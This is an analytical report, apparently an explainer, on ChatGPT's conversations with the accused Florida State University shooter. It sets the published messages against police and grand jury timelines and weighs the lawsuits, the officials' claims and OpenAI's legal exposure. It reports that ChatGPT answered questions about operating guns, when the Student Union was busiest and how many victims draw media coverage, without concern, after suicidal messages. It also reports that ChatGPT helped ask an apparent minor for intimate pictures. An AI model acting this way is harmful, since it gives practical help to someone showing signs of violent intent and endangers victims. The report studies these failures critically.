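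In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, an opinion piece for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2026) argues that Ikner's questions look damning because readers know what happened next. Most people who consider suicide never become mass shooters, she writes, and it is natural to want information about an attempt on a president's life. She adds that questions scattered across separate conversations may be hard to connect. That last point applies much better to the year before the attack than to the morning of it, when Ikner asked about guns, crowds and publicity within about two hours.

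Her argument is convincing for each subject alone but less so for the combination, since few people are suicidal, identify with fascists, keep returning to McVeigh and then read about shootings at schools, including their own. But even a rare combination would fit many of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If one in a million had a similar history, that would be 900 people, and probably almost none of them would ever attack anyone. One in a million is only an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI can measure the real rate.

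Threat assessment professionals would take the suicidal messages seriously. Suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings, according to Mother Jones (2026), whose reporter interviewed five leaders in the field. Professionals also look for "leakage", or signs of violent intent that a person lets slip beforehand. But chats are incomplete evidence, and threat assessment teams normally gather information from other people and records before judging how dangerous someone is. The grand jury found that the schools and the university had no threats on file. However, an inquiry at Ikner's home would have found guns.

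The best evidence that a plan was taking shape is Ikner's change of subject in March 2025, from political violence to school shootings. His earlier question about whether an FSU student's suicide would make the news may also be linked to his later interest in how the media cover shootings, since both concern how much attention a death would get. That link is easy to see in hindsight, but the earlier question could just as well have come from a suicidal student wondering whether anyone would notice.

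In the published messages that clearly date from before 17 April, Ikner does not state an intention to hurt other people, name a target or set a date. WKMG described a question from the day of the attack as the one that appeared to "set off a plan". On present evidence, the earlier messages show despair and a growing interest in notorious killers more clearly than preparation.

A fairer test would be to give experienced assessors the log up to 16 April, mixed with logs from other users who had asked about similar subjects, without telling them which user was later accused of murder. If the assessors consistently picked out the accused, hindsight would be a poor explanation for the alarm people now feel. There is no public record of anyone trying this, and it would require access to other people's private conversations.

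The photographs Ikner sent ChatGPT of his stepmother's guns are undated. If he sent them in March, while he was reading about Columbine and Virginia Tech, they would considerably strengthen the case that he was developing a plan. If he sent them on the morning of the shooting, they belong with the other questions he asked that day.

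## What did he ask on the day of the shooting, and how did ChatGPT reply?

On the morning of 17 April 2025, Ikner asked ChatGPT what would happen if there were a shooting at FSU. This was the first mention of that possibility in the messages that reporters or lawyers have described. Over roughly two and a half hours, he also asked about news coverage, prison, the Student Union and guns. ChatGPT answered, often in detail, and did not refuse in any of the published exchanges from that morning.

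Florida Phoenix's account of these messages is the closest to the records. It quotes both sides of several exchanges and gives times for two. Askins (2026), *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, has the fullest text of ChatGPT's longer replies but gives no times for them. Madison Askins, who was injured in the attack, filed the federal suit on 14 July 2026. The police affidavit and the grand jury's findings are the best evidence for the attack itself.

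### The messages beside the police account

The message times below come from Florida Phoenix. The movements come from the affidavit and a separate police timeline, both published by the City of Tallahassee, and from the grand jury's findings as Caputo reported them in May 2025.

| Time | Messages to ChatGPT | Police and grand jury account |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9:27 a.m. | Despair, then how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, then the most recent school shooting | |
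| 9:27 | How many victims it takes to attract news coverage, then the same question about FSU | |
| Later that morning, exact times unpublished | Guns, prisons and when the Student Union is busiest | The accused reaches a campus parking garage at about 11:00 |
| 11:51 | | He drives out of the garage |
| 11:54 | How to release the safety on a shotgun | |
| 11:57 | | He parks near the Union, a shotgun fails to fire, and he starts shooting with a handgun |
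| 11:58 | | He kills Tiru Chabba outside the west entrance and shoots others near the bookstore |
| 11:59 | | He kills Robert Morales in the food court |
| 12:00 | | A campus police officer shoots him |

The sources for the right-hand column differ on small points. The grand jury put his arrival at 11:07, while police gave a rounded time of 11:00. According to the City of Tallahassee affidavit, three people were wounded near the bookstore, and a woman fleeing through the food court escaped unhurt. Caputo reports that two were wounded there and that the fleeing woman was shot. Both versions total five wounded, but the affidavit's is more reliable because it lists the victims.

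### Despair, then a question about FSU

The night before, he had told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. The next morning, according to WCTV, he asked about self-worth, wrote about not feeling respected and expressed suicidal feelings. WKMG reports that he was upset about a failed attempt to date someone, and quotes him asking what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug".

ChatGPT tried to console him. The published accounts of that exchange do not mention a crisis line, and WCTV found no indication anywhere in the logs that ChatGPT confronted him about his suicidal thoughts.

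He then asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" Florida Phoenix reports that this was about two hours before the attack, but it was probably closer to two and a half, because WKMG places it before the question that Florida Phoenix timed at 9:27.

ChatGPT began answering within about two seconds. It described a campus lockdown, heavy national news coverage and condolences from the president. In the text Askins quotes, it also predicted vigils, arguments over gun policy, and intense interest in the shooter's identity and motive. The reply ended with an offer to break down how events would unfold in Florida or how students and faculty might feel, and it included no question about why he wanted to know.

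The two federal complaints quote this reply differently. Both versions open with the same words, but the one in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* then becomes a compressed list that omits the lockdown, the condolences and the closing offer. Florida Phoenix, which had the messages, describes both the lockdown and the condolences, so Askins's version is probably closer to the actual reply. Joshi's lawyers may have condensed it, although Ikner could also have asked the question twice.

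Sources also disagree about when the question came. The civil suit filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office places it after the questions about crowds and ammunition. Joshi's complaint, which that suit cites, suggests the same order. WKMG places it first, and WTXL also lists it first.

The order of the questions affects how reasonable ChatGPT's reply looks. After a series of questions about guns and crowds, a question about a shooting at FSU would be very hard to read as curiosity. If WKMG is right, Ikner had sent despairing messages that morning but had not yet asked the practical questions. A student who was afraid of a shooting, or writing an essay about one, might ask how the country would react.

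The despair still gave the question a worrying context, at least if both were part of one conversation. WKMG and WCTV describe the exchange as moving from one subject to the other, which suggests that they were, but neither station says where one stored conversation ended and the next began. Within a single conversation, the model's input for the reply would normally have included his earlier messages.

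### News coverage and prison

Next he asked when the last school shooting had been. ChatGPT replied that there had been one two days earlier and suggested a reason it had received little attention. This answer probably relied on a live web search, because a language model's training data ends well before the model's release. WKMG reports that he also asked why the shooting had not been televised, and that ChatGPT explained how the news media work.

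At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes for a shooting to get into the media. ChatGPT said there was no official threshold but gave a rough one, then listed other circumstances that make national coverage more likely. The complaints quote the reply at length, and in the quoted text ChatGPT did not express concern or ask why he wanted to know.

About a minute later he asked whether that many victims at FSU would be enough. ChatGPT replied that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage". According to Askins, it cited the 2014 shooting at FSU's library as evidence and invited him to ask how coverage varies between kinds of institution.

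This is the most troubling of the published exchanges that don't concern weapons. His first question could have come from someone studying the press, but he almost immediately sent a second that applied the answer to his own university. ChatGPT had both questions and its previous answer to work from, and it treated the second question as a request for more facts about the news.

He also asked what had happened to other mass shooters, whether most school shooters are convicted and whether Florida has a maximum security prison. WCTV and a 2026 report by Caputo place these questions hours before the attack, while WKMG lists the prison question after his first questions about guns. ChatGPT confirmed that Florida has such prisons, "and quite a few of them". According to the complaints, it also described the legal process, likely sentences and imprisonment. The questions suggest that he was considering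 what would happen if he survived, although he had sent suicidal messages earlier that morning.

### When the Student Union was busiest

Ikner asked ChatGPT what time the FSU Student Union was busiest. ChatGPT named a period of the day and explained why people gather then. According to both complaints, it also gave a second busy time, unprompted, on another day of the week. It did not caution him or ask him any questions.

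Florida Phoenix identifies the 11:54 question about the shotgun as Ikner's final request, and WCTV places it three minutes before the shooting. WCTV places the question about the Union a few hours before the attack. Two other reports could give the impression that the Union question came last. WKMG introduces it with "Finally", but may only mean that it is the last item in its own list. WTXL says he asked it before the chat "went silent", which doesn't exclude a later message.

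The attack took place within the period ChatGPT had named. Police say the accused spent most of an hour around the parking garage, getting in and out of his vehicle, before driving towards the Union. He may have been waiting for the crowd ChatGPT had described, or he may have been hesitating. It is also unclear how much he learned from the answer, since as an FSU student he could have worked out on his own when the Union filled up.

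A published time for this question would help show what the answer could have influenced. If he asked before about 11:00, the answer could have affected when he came to campus. If he asked from the garage, it could only have affected how long he stayed there.

### Questions about the guns

Florida Phoenix found that over about two hours ChatGPT told the accused how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun and explained their safety systems. WKMG calls the replies "detailed and technical". Both complaints say ChatGPT also gave him some ordinary safety advice, a standard rule for handling a gun without firing it by accident.

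ChatGPT gave him a clearer warning when he asked whether one of the guns could take ammunition made for another, telling him this would be dangerous. The complaints say it then mentioned a specialist product that might get around the problem. The warning was about the risk of an accident, and ChatGPT did not raise the possibility that he meant to hurt someone.

When Ikner asked about guns, ChatGPT asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and then offered to help recommend a suitable firearm or ammunition, according to Florida Phoenix. The same report says ChatGPT answered without questioning the context of his questions, but it did ask about purpose, as a shop assistant might, to improve the recommendation. ChatGPT's answer did not depend on his reply, and no published account includes one.

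ChatGPT made similar offers after the questions about the country's reaction and news coverage at FSU. Joshi's lawyers argue that OpenAI built the chatbot to keep people talking, partly through follow-up questions. The offers fit that description, though they could equally come from a general tendency to be helpful. Either way, Ikner had received enough encouragement that each new question would have seemed welcome.

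The exchanges in the lawsuits about wounds, ammunition and suppressors have no published times. Askins's lawyers introduce their list of these replies with "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it is accurate but do not claim direct knowledge. Without the messages themselves, these exchanges can't be reliably placed in that morning's timeline.

The lawsuits and the police affidavit also differ on the handgun. Both complaints call it a 9mm Glock and allege that ChatGPT identified it as a 9mm Glock from a photograph. The affidavit records a .45 calibre Glock near the accused and spent .45 casings at the scene. FOX 35 Orlando, summarising the grand jury's findings, identifies the gun as a Glock 21, which is a .45.

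The casings are strong evidence that the police are right about the weapon. ChatGPT may have misidentified it, since Glock pistols of different calibres look similar in photographs. The lawyers could also have taken the calibre from Ikner's question about ammunition, which mentioned 9mm rounds. Or he may have photographed a gun other than the one used in the shooting.

### The last message and the drive to the Union

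At 11:54, Ikner asked how to take the safety off a Remington shotgun. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions and, according to WCTV, offered to "tailor the answer" if he had a different model. It did not caution him or ask what he was about to do.

The complaints differ on where he was at the time. Joshi's lawyers allege that he left the garage at about 11:57, parked beside the Union and then used ChatGPT to learn how to load and operate the shotgun. Askins's lawyers also say he left the garage at about 11:57, but they say he had logged off minutes earlier.

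Neither version fits the official times well. He left the garage at 11:51, according to police, and parked at 11:57, according to the grand jury. If those times are right, he sent his last message between leaving the garage and parking, either while driving or during a stop. The complaints seem to give the time he parked as the time he left.

The grand jury's times also leave almost no time for a conversation after he parked. Caputo reports that an officer shot the accused at 12:00:27, three minutes and three seconds after the first shot, so the first shot was at 11:57:24. If he parked at 11:57, he had less than half a minute to get out, aim the shotgun, put it back and take the handgun.

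Joshi's version is still possible. The message and camera times come from different clocks, which could differ by a minute or two, and the police timeline places the first shot only between 11:56 and 11:57. The log also doesn't record when Ikner read the reply, and he could have parked with ChatGPT's instructions still open on his phone. Location data from the phone might settle the question, but none has been published.

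The reported wording of his 11:54 question did not indicate that he was in a vehicle or on his way to the Union. Where he was matters more to the claim that he relied on ChatGPT's answer, because someone reading instructions with the shotgun beside him is more likely to be following them.

### The shotgun that did not fire

The shotgun he had asked about did not hurt anyone. According to the affidavit, he pointed it at a person identified as J.W., but it "appeared to have a malfunction or was not loaded". He put it back in the vehicle, took out the handgun and began shooting.

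Aidan Stickney, a student who witnessed the attack, described the same sequence to reporters that day. He said he saw a man get out of a car and aim a shotgun at another man, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The gun jammed, and the man went back to his car for a handgun. FSU's police chief, Jason Trumbower, said investigators had no evidence that anyone had been shot with the shotgun, TribLive reported. The grand jury later found that the shotgun's failure had slowed the attack, according to WLRN.

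Much of the 2026 coverage leaves out the shotgun's failure. WCTV gives the time between ChatGPT explaining how to ready "the weapon" and Ikner shooting the first victim, without saying that he shot that victim with a different weapon. Caputo's April 2026 report also puts the shotgun answer next to the start of the shooting and omits the failure, although the headline of her article a year earlier had mentioned a jammed gun. WKMG says investigators believe Ikner used both guns in the shooting, while PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* describes him as firing a handgun.

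Both federal complaints acknowledge that the shotgun failed. The state's civil suit instead alleges that ChatGPT explained the Glock to Ikner minutes before the attack. The published messages don't support that timing, because the exchange at 11:54 was about the shotgun. ChatGPT had answered questions about a Glock earlier that morning, but no one has published the times of those exchanges.

No shot from the shotgun hit anyone, which greatly weakens any claim that ChatGPT's last answer, about that gun's safety, directly caused a death or injury. The answer may still have affected what he did, because he may have felt readier to start if he thought he had two working guns. But he may also have been determined to go ahead whatever ChatGPT said. It isn't possible to tell which from the messages.

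The shotgun's failure to fire also doesn't show that ChatGPT gave him bad instructions. The instructions may have been correct but the gun faulty or unloaded, or he may have followed them incorrectly. They may also have been wrong for his model. Police found live shotgun rounds in and around the Union, so he had probably brought ammunition, but that doesn't show whether the gun was loaded when he aimed it.

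The earlier replies about the Glock may matter more, because Morales and Chabba were killed with a Glock, but it is unclear how much Ikner needed them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the local sheriff, Walt McNeil, said after the attack that Ikner had taken part in several of his office's training programmes. McNeil did not say whether any involved shooting. Ikner's questions to ChatGPT were basic, which suggests he was unfamiliar with the guns or wanted reassurance about them.

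The shotgun's failure to fire matters less in judging ChatGPT's behavior, because ChatGPT answered before anyone could know the gun would fail, and a working gun might have made the attack worse. Neither the affidavit nor the press accounts of the grand jury's findings include a firearms examiner's report, which could help establish whether the gun was defective, unloaded or wrongly operated.

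## Do the officials' descriptions match the released messages?

The published messages support what Attorney General Uthmeier said about ammunition and close range, and part of what he said about the time of day. They do not show ChatGPT advising the accused on which type of gun to use or where on campus to go. OpenAI's description of the replies is mostly accurate but omits what ChatGPT failed to do. State Attorney Campbell has not described the messages.

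### What Uthmeier claimed in April

Uthmeier's claims became more definite over twelve days. In his video of 9 April, he said only that ChatGPT "may have likely been used" to help the gunman. The messages support this, since they show the accused asking ChatGPT practical questions on the morning of the attack. But in a post the same day, quoted by Legal Newsline, Uthmeier said that OpenAI's activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". The messages can't establish that, because they don't show whether the attack would have gone differently without them.

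On 21 April he told reporters that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice to the shooter", according to WKMG's *Florida’s probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting* (2026). He then listed five subjects of that advice, which Fox 13 News quotes in *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The written announcement from the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes no messages, so outsiders can check his list only against what reporters and lawyers have published.

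| What ChatGPT advised on, according to Uthmeier | What the published messages show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of gun | ChatGPT explained guns the accused asked about and offered to recommend one, but no recommendation has appeared | Not checkable |
| Which ammunition went with which gun | He asked whether one kind would work in a shotgun, and ChatGPT answered with a warning | Supported |
| Usefulness at short range | He asked how deadly shotgun shells were at close range, and ChatGPT answered directly | Supported |
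| Time of day to encounter more people | He asked when the Student Union was busiest, and ChatGPT named a period | Partly supported |
| Place on campus with more people | He named the Union in his question | Not checkable, though the published exchange points the other way |
| "Significant advice" overall | ChatGPT gave detailed practical answers, but their effect on the attack is unknown | Partly supported |

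A "not checkable" description may still be true, because the public has seen only a small part of more than 13,000 messages and Uthmeier's prosecutors may have relied on one that nobody has printed. But WCTV, WKMG, Florida Phoenix and *The New York Times* all obtained messages, and none has reported a reply telling the accused which gun to take or where to find a crowd. Such a reply would have been among the most newsworthy lines in the log. The outlets may have missed it or held it back as too dangerous to print, but its absence from the coverage of all four makes it less likely that such a reply exists.

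### Who raised the gun and the place?

In the published messages, the accused raised both. He asked about a Remington shotgun by name and about the Student Union by name.

Florida Phoenix quotes ChatGPT offering to help recommend "the right kind of firearm or ammo", which is the closest support for Uthmeier's claim about the type of gun. The offer shows that ChatGPT would probably have advised Ikner on a choice of weapon if he had asked, but without his next message, it's unclear whether ChatGPT did.

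The accused also had little need of such a recommendation, because both guns came from his family's home. In one paragraph of *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the lawyers say he uploaded photographs of guns he "had obtained". In another, they say the guns were his stepmother's and were photographed at different times. It is not publicly known when he took the guns, so he may have uploaded some of the photographs before then. In that case, ChatGPT could have helped him choose between guns in the house, although no published message shows this.

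Legal Newsline describes messages from 17 April in which the accused uploaded a photograph of shotgun shells after asking about ammunition. Unless he found the picture elsewhere, he probably had the shells with him by then. The phrase "what type of gun to use" suggests someone who still had to choose a weapon, but the published questions fit better with someone learning to operate guns he could already access.

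The claim about place is even weaker. Uthmeier said ChatGPT advised the accused "where on campus would be the place to encounter a higher population". In the published question, the accused named the Union himself and asked only about the time. ChatGPT's answer explained why people gather there, which could have reassured him about the location, but he had already chosen it.

### The time of day and close range

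Uthmeier's claim about timing is correct in substance, since ChatGPT did tell the accused when the Union was busy. But Uthmeier described this as advice on what time would be "appropriate for the shooting", and neither the question nor the published answer mentioned a shooting. The accused had probably asked earlier that morning how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, so the model may have had that question in its input. Uthmeier's wording suggests that ChatGPT connected the two questions and helped anyway. The reply shows no sign of a connection, which fits the opposite criticism, that ChatGPT failed to make a connection it should have made.

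In its summary of the press conference, WTXL reported that Ikner asked about weapons, timing and crowds "in the minutes before" the attack. Only the question about the shotgun's safety has a published time within minutes of the attack. WCTV reported that he asked about the Union a few hours earlier.

Uthmeier's description of the exchange about close range was milder than the message itself. He said ChatGPT had advised on whether a gun would be "useful" at short range. According to Legal Newsline, Ikner asked whether the shells were "really lethal", which is more alarming because he was asking about killing and had already asked about shootings at his university. ChatGPT answered emphatically, and the published excerpt includes no warning or question about his purpose.

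### Was it "significant advice"?

ChatGPT gave the accused plenty of advice, in the common sense of useful answers from a knowledgeable source. Minutes before the attack, it told him how to operate a shotgun. In a narrower sense, advice means recommending a course of action to suit someone's aims. A few replies come close to that, such as the offer to recommend a gun and the mention of a second busy time at the Union, which he hadn't asked for. No published reply recommends an attack or a way of carrying one out.

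The officials' word "significant" is harder to assess because the shotgun didn't fire, Ikner already knew the campus, and nobody has shown how much he needed ChatGPT's explanation of the Glock.

Uthmeier also said that AI bots in general must not advise people "on how to kill others". The best evidence that this happened in the FSU chats would be a paragraph in Joshi's complaint about gunshot wounds and the effects of a shotgun at close range. The messages quoted by Legal Newsline confirm the part about close range, but the part about wounds has appeared only in a summary by lawyers. If the log contains that exchange as they describe it, Uthmeier's description would be much more accurate than the press reports suggest, and reporters would have had good reason not to print the exchange.

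### What the state's lawsuit kept and changed

The Florida Attorney General brought a civil suit on 1 June 2026. Its passage on the FSU shooting does not repeat the claims that ChatGPT advised the accused on the type of gun and the place. This may be because the state's lawyers took their quotations from Joshi's complaint, which doesn't quote any such advice either.

The suit adds a new inaccuracy by saying the accused asked how many people he would need to kill "to become notorious". In the messages, he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media, and then asked about FSU. A desire for notoriety is a reasonable inference from those two questions, but the suit presents that inference as his actual question.

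The suit also omits the part of ChatGPT's reply about the Union that would have been much stronger evidence for the state. The reply named two busy times, and the shooting took place during the first. The suit quotes the second, which was on a different day of the week from the attack.

Joshi's complaint, in turn, cites Uthmeier's remark about murder charges, so the two lawsuits can seem to confirm each other.

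### OpenAI's description of the replies

On 21 April, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters said that ChatGPT's replies were factual, that the information was public, and that ChatGPT did not encourage harm. OpenAI has kept to that defence since. Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, repeated her wording in May after Joshi sued, according to PBS.

The first part is mostly right for the morning of the attack. WCTV, which had the logs, also wrote that ChatGPT "appears to give factual responses". But ChatGPT also predicted how the country and the media would react to a shooting at FSU, and speculated about why an earlier shooting had received little coverage. It may also have misidentified the accused's .45 handgun in a photograph as a 9mm.

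"Factual responses" describes only part of the log. ChatGPT also consoled the accused, chose his clothes, wrote his messages to women and, according to Florida Phoenix, took part in sexual role-play about a real student three days before the shooting.

OpenAI's claim that the information was publicly available is plausible, since gun makers publish manuals and anyone can find out when a student building is busy. Nobody has published a check of each answer against public sources, though. Ikner could have pieced most of the information together from web pages, but ChatGPT did some of that work for him by identifying items in his photographs and applying a general answer about news coverage to his university.

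The claim about encouragement holds up if it refers only to the attack. In the published replies, ChatGPT does not praise violence, urge the accused to act or express approval of a shooting. Some replies were still welcoming in a way that looks bad beside the questions. When he asked why a recent school shooting had not been on television, ChatGPT began its answer with "Great question", according to Legal Newsline. The stock phrase praised his question about the media, not the shooting. ChatGPT's offer to recommend a gun or ammunition is harder to excuse, because it invited more questions about weapons on a morning when he had written about despair and asked about a shooting at FSU.

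The claim is much harder to defend if it covers every conversation. Florida Phoenix reports that in September 2024 the accused told ChatGPT he was talking online to a girl who was a minor, and that ChatGPT told him this wasn't legal. But in March 2025 ChatGPT helped him write a message asking an online girlfriend, apparently the same girl, for intimate pictures. It may not have connected the two conversations. OpenAI's sentence begins "In this case" and was a response to questions about the shooting, so the company probably did not mean it to cover this exchange.

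The biggest gap in OpenAI's account is that it covers only what ChatGPT said. Critics mainly object that ChatGPT didn't stop, express concern or ask why Ikner wanted to know. The one published question it asked about his purpose only led into its offer to recommend a gun. This criticism would apply even if every part of OpenAI's statement about the attack were true.

The omission is more noticeable because OpenAI had told WCTV in early April that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent and respond in a safe and appropriate way". By that standard, showing that the information was public isn't enough, because the same fact may be harmless to give one person and dangerous to give another. Waters also later told NPR, in the story Michigan Public carried, that OpenAI works to strengthen its safeguards "to detect harmful intent", but she did not say whether they had detected any in this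 case.

According to Fox 13 News, Uthmeier said at his press conference that OpenAI had indicated that improvements and changes were needed. In its public statements, OpenAI has promised continued improvement but has not conceded that ChatGPT should have answered the accused differently.

### Quotation and interpretation in the Joshi complaint

Joshi's complaint quotes at length from ChatGPT's replies about how many victims attract news coverage, when the Union is busy, and how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. The first two quotations agree with the parts of the log that reporters printed. The third is condensed, so it is less reliable as a quotation.

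The lawyers' introductions to these passages do not closely match the quotations. The lawyers say ChatGPT discussed how many deaths a school shooting would need to get "the most attention", but the accused had asked what it usually takes to get into the media. They also call the reply "advice" and "recommendations", but the quoted text only describes how the press behaves.

They also say that this reply drew on an earlier shooting at FSU. In Legal Newsline's extracts, ChatGPT cites that shooting in its next answer, after the accused asked about FSU specifically. The complaint's account of the chats leaves out that second question. The omission is odd because the question is some of the best evidence that the conversation was cause for concern.

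Other passages summarise messages without quoting them. The summaries alone don't establish what the messages said, but anyone with the log could check them. According to one, ChatGPT gave its standard suicide hotline response only twice, despite numerous questions about suicide. WCTV found at least one mention of the hotline, which is consistent with that claim. The claims that ChatGPT flattered the accused and "bonded" with him over video games are partly checkable, since the log would show any compliments but not necessarily whether he felt a bond.

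The lawyers' boldest claims are interpretations. They write that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" the accused's delusions, endorsed his view of himself as sane and rational, and helped convince him that violence can be required to bring about change, but they quote no message to support any of this. In describing the chats, they also never specify what the delusions were. The published messages show loneliness, self-loathing, suicidal feelings and sympathy for fascists, but none of these is a clinical delusion, which is a fixed false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it.

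Some of the published replies also weaken the claim that ChatGPT endorsed Ikner's sanity. WKMG reported that it sometimes told him it couldn't diagnose him and suggested a counsellor. The claim about violence and political change is more serious, and Ikner's questions about Timothy McVeigh make it more plausible that the subject came up. But no one has published ChatGPT's answers to those questions. Even one of them could show whether it argued for political violence, explained why some people defend it, or rejected it.

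The complaint also says that the chats "emboldened" Ikner. The log could support this claim about his state of mind only indirectly, for example if he had written that ChatGPT's answers gave him confidence. He has said nothing publicly about what the chats meant to him.

The lawyers say in some paragraphs that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" and never recognised a threat, and in others that it encouraged a massacre. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though the law allows plaintiffs to plead alternative versions of the facts. The published messages support the first description far better than the second.

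### From "asked about" to "advised on"

News reports of 21 April describe the same press conference differently. WTXL wrote that the chats "included questions about" weapons, ammunition, timing and crowds. In the *New York Times* article *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*, Mazzei quoted Uthmeier's phrase about significant advice but said the suspect "asked about" a gun's power and its ammunition.

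Other reports strengthened Uthmeier's claims. A *Washington Post* story carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reported the allegation that ChatGPT had advised the accused which ammunition to use "and where and when to strike". Uthmeier had said "which ammo went with which gun", which refers to compatibility. According to the story, police also allege that the people behind attacks in Florida and Canada had told ChatGPT they meant to hurt others. No published message from the accused in Florida states such an intention.

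WKMG had the messages, but its description of them changed. On 9 April it printed Ikner's question about when the student union was busiest. On 21 April it reported that investigators had records of him asking about the best gun and "the optimal time and place on FSU's campus to kill the most people". If he had typed anything like that, ChatGPT's failure to refuse would be far worse than any failure now public. The station quoted no such message, and the sentence was probably a loose summary of Uthmeier's remarks.

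The Morales family's lawyers also became more certain. On 6 April they had "reason to believe" that ChatGPT may have advised the gunman. Within a week, according to The Washington Times (2026), one of the lawyers, Ryan Hobbs, said the communications had "confirmed" that the gunman "sought and received assistance". That last phrase is more accurate than "advised" because it conveys both that the gunman asked and that ChatGPT answered. But Hobbs went further by saying the assistance concerned how to conduct the shooting.

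Some later descriptions aren't attributed to any speaker. The OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, says Ikner obtained "tactical advice" before carrying out the attack. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. It also treats Ikner's guilt as settled. Researchers who count AI incidents may use the entry without checking the messages or even the news article it is based on.

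Headlines about the lawsuits departed from the messages in the same way. An IBTimes UK headline attributes to the lawsuit the claim that ChatGPT told the gunman what kind of victims to target for more attention. The reply in the complaint was about which shootings receive news coverage and did not suggest targeting anyone. It is still disturbing, given that the gunman was the one asking.

At least one error makes the chats sound less troubling than they were. Police1, citing WCTV, says the discussions did not turn towards violence until days before the shooting, but Ikner's questions about the Oklahoma City bombing go back to 2024.

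The verb officials choose to describe ChatGPT's role affects how people judge both Ikner and OpenAI. If ChatGPT chose the gun, the time and the place, then much of the planning was not Ikner's. His defence could use that to argue against a death sentence, which is presumably not what Uthmeier intends. Whether ChatGPT answered questions or counselled a crime also matters to the legal theory Uthmeier is testing against OpenAI.

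The verb also affects which safeguard people think was missing. If a chatbot proposes a target, it needs a safeguard that blocks such proposals. The published messages point to a different failure, in which ChatGPT kept answering questions that could each have an innocent purpose, even after earlier ones had given reason for concern.

"Asked about" can also mislead because it leaves out ChatGPT's replies, which were detailed, mentioned things the accused hadn't asked for and offered further help. A fair short description would be that he asked ChatGPT about guns, crowds and news coverage, and it answered without raising any concern about violence.

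## Could ChatGPT's answers make OpenAI legally responsible?

On the public evidence, Florida would struggle to convict OpenAI of murder, because the law its Attorney General has cited requires proof that someone intended the killings. The civil suits have a better chance because negligence and product liability don't require proof of intent, but the plaintiffs still have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths and injuries.

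### What Florida's principal statute requires

Under section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, a person is a principal if they commit a crime, or if they "aid[], abet[], counsel[], hire[], or otherwise procure[]" one that someone then commits or attempts. A principal faces the same charge and punishment as the gunman, even if they were not at the scene. The Florida Attorney General's Office summarised this rule when it announced the criminal investigation.

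Those verbs are broad enough to cover a shop assistant who explains how a gun works to a customer who later commits murder, but the courts also require intent. In *Staten v. State* (1988), Florida's Supreme Court held that a principal must intend the crime to happen and do something to help the other person commit it. A getaway driver who knows about a robbery beforehand and waits for the robbers meets that test. Florida's standard jury instructions require a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and some act or word that was meant to help and did. Knowing about a crime isn't enough by itself, although jurors can infer intent from what a person knew and did.

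Help can count as aiding a crime even if it wasn't decisive. In an 1894 Alabama case, a judge named Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whose pursuers meant to kill him. The court held that Tally's help counted even if the killing would have happened anyway. If a Florida court took the same view, it would matter less to the criminal case that Ikner already knew the campus or could have looked up the same facts.

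### Whose intent could count?

Florida law defines a "person" to include corporations, so prosecutors can charge OpenAI, but not ChatGPT, which is software. American courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees or agents commit in the course of their work, and they treat those people's intent as the company's. No established rule treats a program's output as evidence of intent in the same way. ChatGPT answered Ikner within seconds, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the messages before the attack.

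Prosecutors would therefore need to find a human being with the required intent. The obvious candidate would be an employee who had read the messages that morning and let them continue, but no such employee is known. Executives may have known that some users would ask about violence, but that is very different from intending a particular attack. In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by running services they knew the group used. The decision interpreted a federal statute and doesn't bind Florida's criminal courts, but its reasoning would help OpenAI.

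Prosecutors could also try to combine what different employees knew. A federal appeals court accepted that approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals. But combining employees' knowledge would not show that any one of them wanted somebody dead.

Uthmeier's description of the investigation fits manslaughter better. According to Michigan Public, he said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and whether people had foreseen such tragedies and carried on for profit. The phrase "should have done" suggests negligence. Under section 782.07 of the Florida Statutes, killing someone through "culpable negligence" is manslaughter. Culpable negligence means a reckless disregard for human life and does not require an intent to kill.

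A manslaughter charge would not require prosecutors to find someone who wanted the attack to happen, but they would still have to prove extreme carelessness beyond a reasonable doubt and link it to two deaths that another man is accused of causing deliberately. Uthmeier's office has publicly cited only the rule on principals, so it is unclear whether his prosecutors are considering manslaughter.

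### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier attributed his remark about murder charges to his prosecutors. Whether it is right depends on what the imagined person knew.

A gun shop employee who explained a shotgun's safety to a stranger would almost certainly not be charged. A friend who had answered all of Ikner's published questions would face much greater legal risk. By 11:54 that morning, the friend would have heard Ikner express despair and ask about a shooting at FSU, news coverage and crowds. A jury could reasonably conclude that the friend understood Ikner was planning a shooting and chose to help.

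Charging someone also takes less evidence than convicting them. Prosecutors need probable cause for an arrest but proof beyond a reasonable doubt at trial. The friend could say he thought the questions were morbid curiosity or coursework, and no published reply approves of an attack, which would support that defence. So Uthmeier's remark is defensible as a prediction that the friend would be charged, but much less convincing as a prediction that he would be convicted.

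Jurors would infer the friend's intent from what any adult would have understood, but there is no agreed way to infer a language model's intent. The friend would also remember the whole morning, whereas the public doesn't know how many of the earlier messages ChatGPT had available when it gave each answer.

### The subpoenas and the state of the investigation

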